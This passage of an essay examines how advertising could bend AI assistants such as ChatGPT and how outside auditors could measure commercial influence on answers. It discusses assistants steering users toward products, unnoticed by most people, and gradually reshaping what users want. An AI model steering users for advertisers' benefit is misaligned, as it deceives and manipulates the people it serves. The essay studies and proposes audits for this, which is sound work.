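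The pressures that changed feeds still apply to AI assistants. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that advertisers become a second group of customers with more money than the users, so the developer starts to shape its users to suit the advertisers. Digiday quotes a critic who calls the choice between user trust and advertiser value a "dual-alignment problem" and doubts that it can be solved. Soon after the launch, *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reported that OpenAI planned to test more conversational ads. These could stay in a separate box, but ads that answer questions are harder to distinguish from the assistant itself.

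OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about the cards below the answer, which people can see. But those measures would be a poor way to detect a change in the answers themselves, because most participants in the book experiment didn't notice the model steering them.

Advertising could affect the answers even if no advertiser paid for a mention. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT that users like equally. When asked about building muscle, one version describes a training plan, while the other covers protein and equipment in more detail. The second creates more openings for ads and earns more. If the company counts ad revenue when it chooses between such versions, answers will drift towards things people can buy, as Facebook's posts drifted towards things people argue about. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness,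 and there is no evidence that it has counted ad revenue when choosing a version.

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the chance that an assistant recommends a product when somebody has paid to promote it, minus the chance that it does so in the same conversation when nobody has paid. This is like uplift, but applied to the assistant's recommendations, and an auditor could test it.

Outside researchers could run part of this test today. Any business can buy ads through OpenAI's self-serve system, so they could work with a few companies to switch their campaigns on and off at random while asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions. They could also compare free accounts that accept ads with free accounts that have turned them off. If ChatGPT normally recommends a brand in 20 percent of answers, detecting a rise to 22 percent would take about 6,600 answers in each group by the usual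 rule of thumb. The audit of ChatGPT's ads involved far more conversations than that.

Subtler influence is harder to measure. An assistant could praise a whole category of products, steer the user towards a shop, or gradually change what the user wants over months, all without naming a brand. Conversation logs wouldn't be enough to measure this influence. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, found 67 conversations in a company's database in which someone wanted help with a purchase. Only 18 contained a later message on the same subject, and no user said whether they had bought anything. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but people rarely have a reason to tell a chatbot what they bought.

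Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* reports that OpenAI's system controls where every ad appears and that advertisers see only overall results. This protects users' privacy, but also means that only OpenAI can connect what ChatGPT told a person with what that person did next.

Even a perfect test that switched ad campaigns on and off would miss a drift in the model itself, because every account would get the same altered answers. To check for this drift, an auditor would need the model's standing instructions, the rewards used in its training, and the results that decided which version OpenAI released. The most useful item would be the list of metrics that a new version has to improve or protect, since it would show whether they include ad revenue or anything that rises with it.
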